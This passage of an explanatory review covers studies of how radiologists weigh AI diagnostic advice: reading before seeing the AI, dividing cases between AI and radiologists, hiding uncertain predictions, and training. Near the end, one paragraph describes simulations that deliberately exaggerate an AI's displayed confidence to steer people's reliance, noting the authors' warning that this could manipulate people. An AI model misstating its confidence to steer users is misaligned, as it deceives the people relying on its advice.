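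The direction of the AI's error may matter more. Radiologists also went too low 73% of the time when the AI's suggestion was too low, compared with going too high 58% of the time when it was too high. This fits the evidence from Nottingham that false reassurance is harder to resist than a false alarm, but the comparison is based on four suggestions of each kind.

### Reading the image before seeing the AI

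Recording a diagnosis first protects a radiologist's own search from the AI's influence, but it may also make her stick to a wrong answer.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the timing of AI advice with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis, which they could then change. The AI gave a confidence level for every finding and marked those at 60% or more with a red triangle.

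| | AI shown from the start | AI shown after a first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Correct on all findings | 91% | 90% |

The two middle rows cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the diagnostic standard is most reliable. Committing first seems to have reduced reliance on the AI both when it was wrong and when it was right. Taken at face value, it gained four points in the first situation and lost two in the second, so it would raise accuracy only with an AI that was wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings. (The break-even calculation is not from Fogliato and colleagues, and with so few readers both differences could be due to chance.)

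The overall accuracy figures say little about skill, because someone who marked every finding absent would have been right 93% of the time.

The readers who committed to a diagnosis first made little use of the AI, changing their answer in only 5% of the cases where the AI's diagnosis differed. They called the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, though this difference was not statistically significant. Both groups spent about 190 seconds per image.

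Radiologists who commit to a reading first sometimes still accept the AI's advice. In the German PRAIM study, they accepted 48% of the alerts they saw after recording a normal reading. Those alerts were rare, pointed to one region and required an answer. The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, had to go back through a list of 33 findings and could move on without responding to a disagreement. A hospital that wants an unaided read first may therefore do better to follow it with a few specific questions than with the AI's full output.

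Fogliato and colleagues also provide a small test of whether reading the image unaided first helps readers catch findings the AI misses. Of the findings the AI failed to flag, readers missed 27% when they saw its output from the start and 25% when they committed to their own reading first. The standard errors were four and seven points, so committing first could have helped a good deal or not at all.

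### Dividing the cases between radiologists and AI

Agarwal and colleagues propose that radiologists and AI should mostly work on different cases. A radiologist who never sees the AI's prediction can neither follow a wrong one nor give too little weight to a right one. Their policy assigns cases in four steps:

1. The AI examines every X-ray and gives a probability for a single finding, such as airspace opacity.
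2. For each level of that probability, the researchers use their experimental data to estimate the cost of mistakes when the AI decides alone, when a radiologist decides alone, and when a radiologist decides with the AI's prediction. A false alarm counts half as much as a miss, which was the median radiologist's own trade-off.
3. They put a dollar value on a missed finding and add $10 for each reading by a radiologist, with or without AI. The AI's own reading is free.
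4. The X-ray goes to whichever of the three has the lowest total cost.

Suppose that, for patients to whom the AI assigns a certain probability, the AI alone makes errors as harmful as five misses per 100 patients, and a radiologist alone makes errors as harmful as three. Having a radiologist read all 100 X-rays costs $1,000 and prevents the equivalent of two misses, so it is justified only if preventing one miss is worth more than $500.

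For airspace opacity, the AI decides almost every case if a miss is assumed to cost less than $100. As the assumed cost rises, more cases go to radiologists, but never more than 51%, and they read most of these without AI. The AI handles the rest mainly because it does better alone than radiologists do with its help when it is confident that the finding is absent. Radiologists do better when the AI is uncertain. The division of cases with the fewest costly mistakes also saves $4.90 per patient in reading costs compared with having a radiologist read every case without AI.

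The result depends on how radiologists use the AI. If they correctly combined its predictions with their own evidence, many more cases would go to radiologists with AI under the same calculation. If each miss is assumed to cost $10,000, the AI would still decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist would reach the same decision.

Agarwal and colleagues consider one finding at a time, but a radiologist has to judge the whole image. If the AI is confident that there is no opacity but unsure about the heart, someone still has to read the X-ray, and most of the saving disappears. The researchers also assume that radiologists would read as they did in the experiment, but a radiologist who knows she receives only the cases the AI was unsure about might expect more disease and change her threshold.

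The policy also means that no radiologist reviews the cases the AI decides, so the AI's mistakes in those cases reach the patient uncorrected. The estimates account for these mistakes, but only for the 2019 program and the Stanford patients in the experiment. The researchers calculated the benefits from existing readings and did not test the policy on new cases. A hospital would also face legal and regulatory obstacles to leaving a diagnosis to software. The Swedish MASAI trial tested a less drastic division of work, in which the AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram.

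In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for a better division in the same chest X-ray data, using the readings of the 159 radiologists in the single-reading design. Their model chooses among the same three options but uses the X-ray itself as well as the AI's probability. They trained it on 259 X-rays and tested it on the other 65.

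The score is one minus the distance between the stated probability and the diagnostic standard. When radiologists' time was assumed to cost nothing, the model scored about 0.025 higher than using a radiologist with AI for every case, which was the best single option. Its probabilities were therefore about 2.5 percentage points closer to the standard on average.

| Finding | AI alone | Radiologist with AI | Division chosen by the model |
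|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0.697 | 0.771 | 0.795 |
| Cardiomediastinal abnormality | 0.768 | 0.743 | 0.768 |

For cardiomediastinal abnormalities, the model did no better than the AI alone, although it involved radiologists in 79% of those cases. Its apparent gain there came from comparing it with a rule that had to use the same option for both findings. A simpler rule that used the AI alone for cardiomediastinal abnormalities and a radiologist with AI for opacity would have achieved half of the total gain, though this comparison is not from Gao and colleagues. The remaining gain, on opacity, is based on 65 X-rays and one split of the data.

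The gain also disappears when the penalty for using radiologists' time is large. If each radiologist reading subtracts 0.10 or more from the score, the model assigns every case to the AI, which is also the best single option.

### Showing less of the AI's output

A less drastic change is to show radiologists the AI's prediction only for some cases, or only as a broad category. This might help because radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did worse when they saw predictions from the middle of the range.

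The most thorough test comes from outside radiology. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people online to judge whether statements were true, after showing them an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. They first measured how often people were right at each level of the AI's estimate. They used these results to predict the best policy for using the AI, then tested it and four others in a second round. Their plan for that round, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), was to have 2,000 participants judge eight statements under each policy.

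The best policy depends on two comparisons. If people who see a confident AI prediction are right less often than the AI, the AI should decide those cases alone. For the other cases, the policy depends on whether people are right more often when they see the exact prediction or only the word "uncertain". Suppose people are right 80% of the time when they see a prediction of 30% or 70%, but only 70% of the time when they see 50%. If predictions of 30% and 70% are equally common, replacing both with "uncertain" lowers accuracy by ten points, because "uncertain" then means 50% on average.

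Showing people detailed AI predictions helped in the fact-checking experiment. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high and showed people its exact prediction on the rest, though hiding the prediction on those cases worked about as well. When people had to make every decision, they did best with the exact prediction. A three-level signal similar to a traffic light worked about as well, and giving them no AI help was significantly worse.

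Withholding the AI's uncertain predictions reduced accuracy little when the AI handled the confident cases, but withholding all its predictions deprived people of useful advice. The researchers estimate that with a newer AI, GPT-5.6 Sol, people would still judge a substantial share of the statements, but the combination would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

In the same paper, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky describe a study by Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) in which, by contrast, simply recommending one of two actions worked better than full disclosure. But the AI in that study had all the information that people had, so it would have done even better without them. The result may not apply to chest radiologists, whose own readings contained information that the AI's predictions lacked.

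Simple labels can also give advice more influence than it deserves. In the veterinary experiment, radiologists who saw the AI from the start reported 20% of the findings it rated just below 60% and 48% of those it rated just above. The AI's confidence was nearly the same for both groups, so the red triangle marking findings above 60% probably caused most of the jump. Among radiologists who committed to their own reading before seeing the AI, the share rose from 25% to 40%. A simple label may correct a tendency to underweight the AI, but it also makes the AI's errors more harmful. The Rhode Island radiologists, who saw only "normal" or "abnormal", missed many more cancers when the label was wrong.

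A program that hides its uncertain predictions needs to indicate when it has withheld one. Radiologists often take an unmarked image to mean that the AI found nothing, so without a notice they may mistake an uncertain result for a negative one.

The opposite approach is to exaggerate the AI's confidence so that people who underweight its advice give it the right weight. Gao and colleagues simulated this using a model of human behaviour based on data from earlier experiments. In the simulations, the best such display raised accuracy from 76.8% to 77.6% on an art task and from 72.2% to 73.3% on a sarcasm task. The AI alone would have scored 77.7% and 77.6%. Exaggerated confidence also makes wrong advice more persuasive, and a radiologist who discovered the exaggeration might stop trusting the program. Gao and colleagues warn that methods like theirs could manipulate people or increase overreliance.

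### Training the radiologist or the AI

Ideally, radiologists would learn to use the AI's output correctly. The delegation calculation suggests this could be valuable, but Agarwal and colleagues leave to future work which training or experience would achieve it.

A short introduction is evidently not enough, since the participants in their experiment had already received one. No experiment discussed here compared radiologists who had practised with feedback on the AI's mistakes to those who had not. Radiologists in hospitals rejected fewer embolism flags over time, but nobody knows whether they were right to, so their experience is a poor substitute for such a test.

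The right training depends on the cause of the error. In the model that best fits the chest X-ray data, radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, where the correct weight for each is 1. That suggests teaching them how much weight to give the AI's output. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that their fact-checkers judged the AI's reliability about right but were overconfident in their own assessments, so feedback on their own accuracy would suit them better.

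Training also has to address overlapping evidence, because only raising trust in the AI can make double counting more harmful. One suggestion, from an interview about this research on the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy website, is to train people to reason better about probabilities and to combine several pieces of information, though this is described there as hard.

The other suggestion in the interview is to train the AI to focus on information the radiologist is not already using. That would reduce the overlap, and in the model of Amin and colleagues, any AI helps if the overlap is small enough.

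Such an AI might be less accurate on its own than one trained to find everything, which would make it a worse choice for cases that no radiologist reads. It also wouldn't correct underweighting. A radiologist who gives the AI's evidence a quarter of its proper weight would still lose most of its benefit, and she would lose more if the evidence were entirely new to her.
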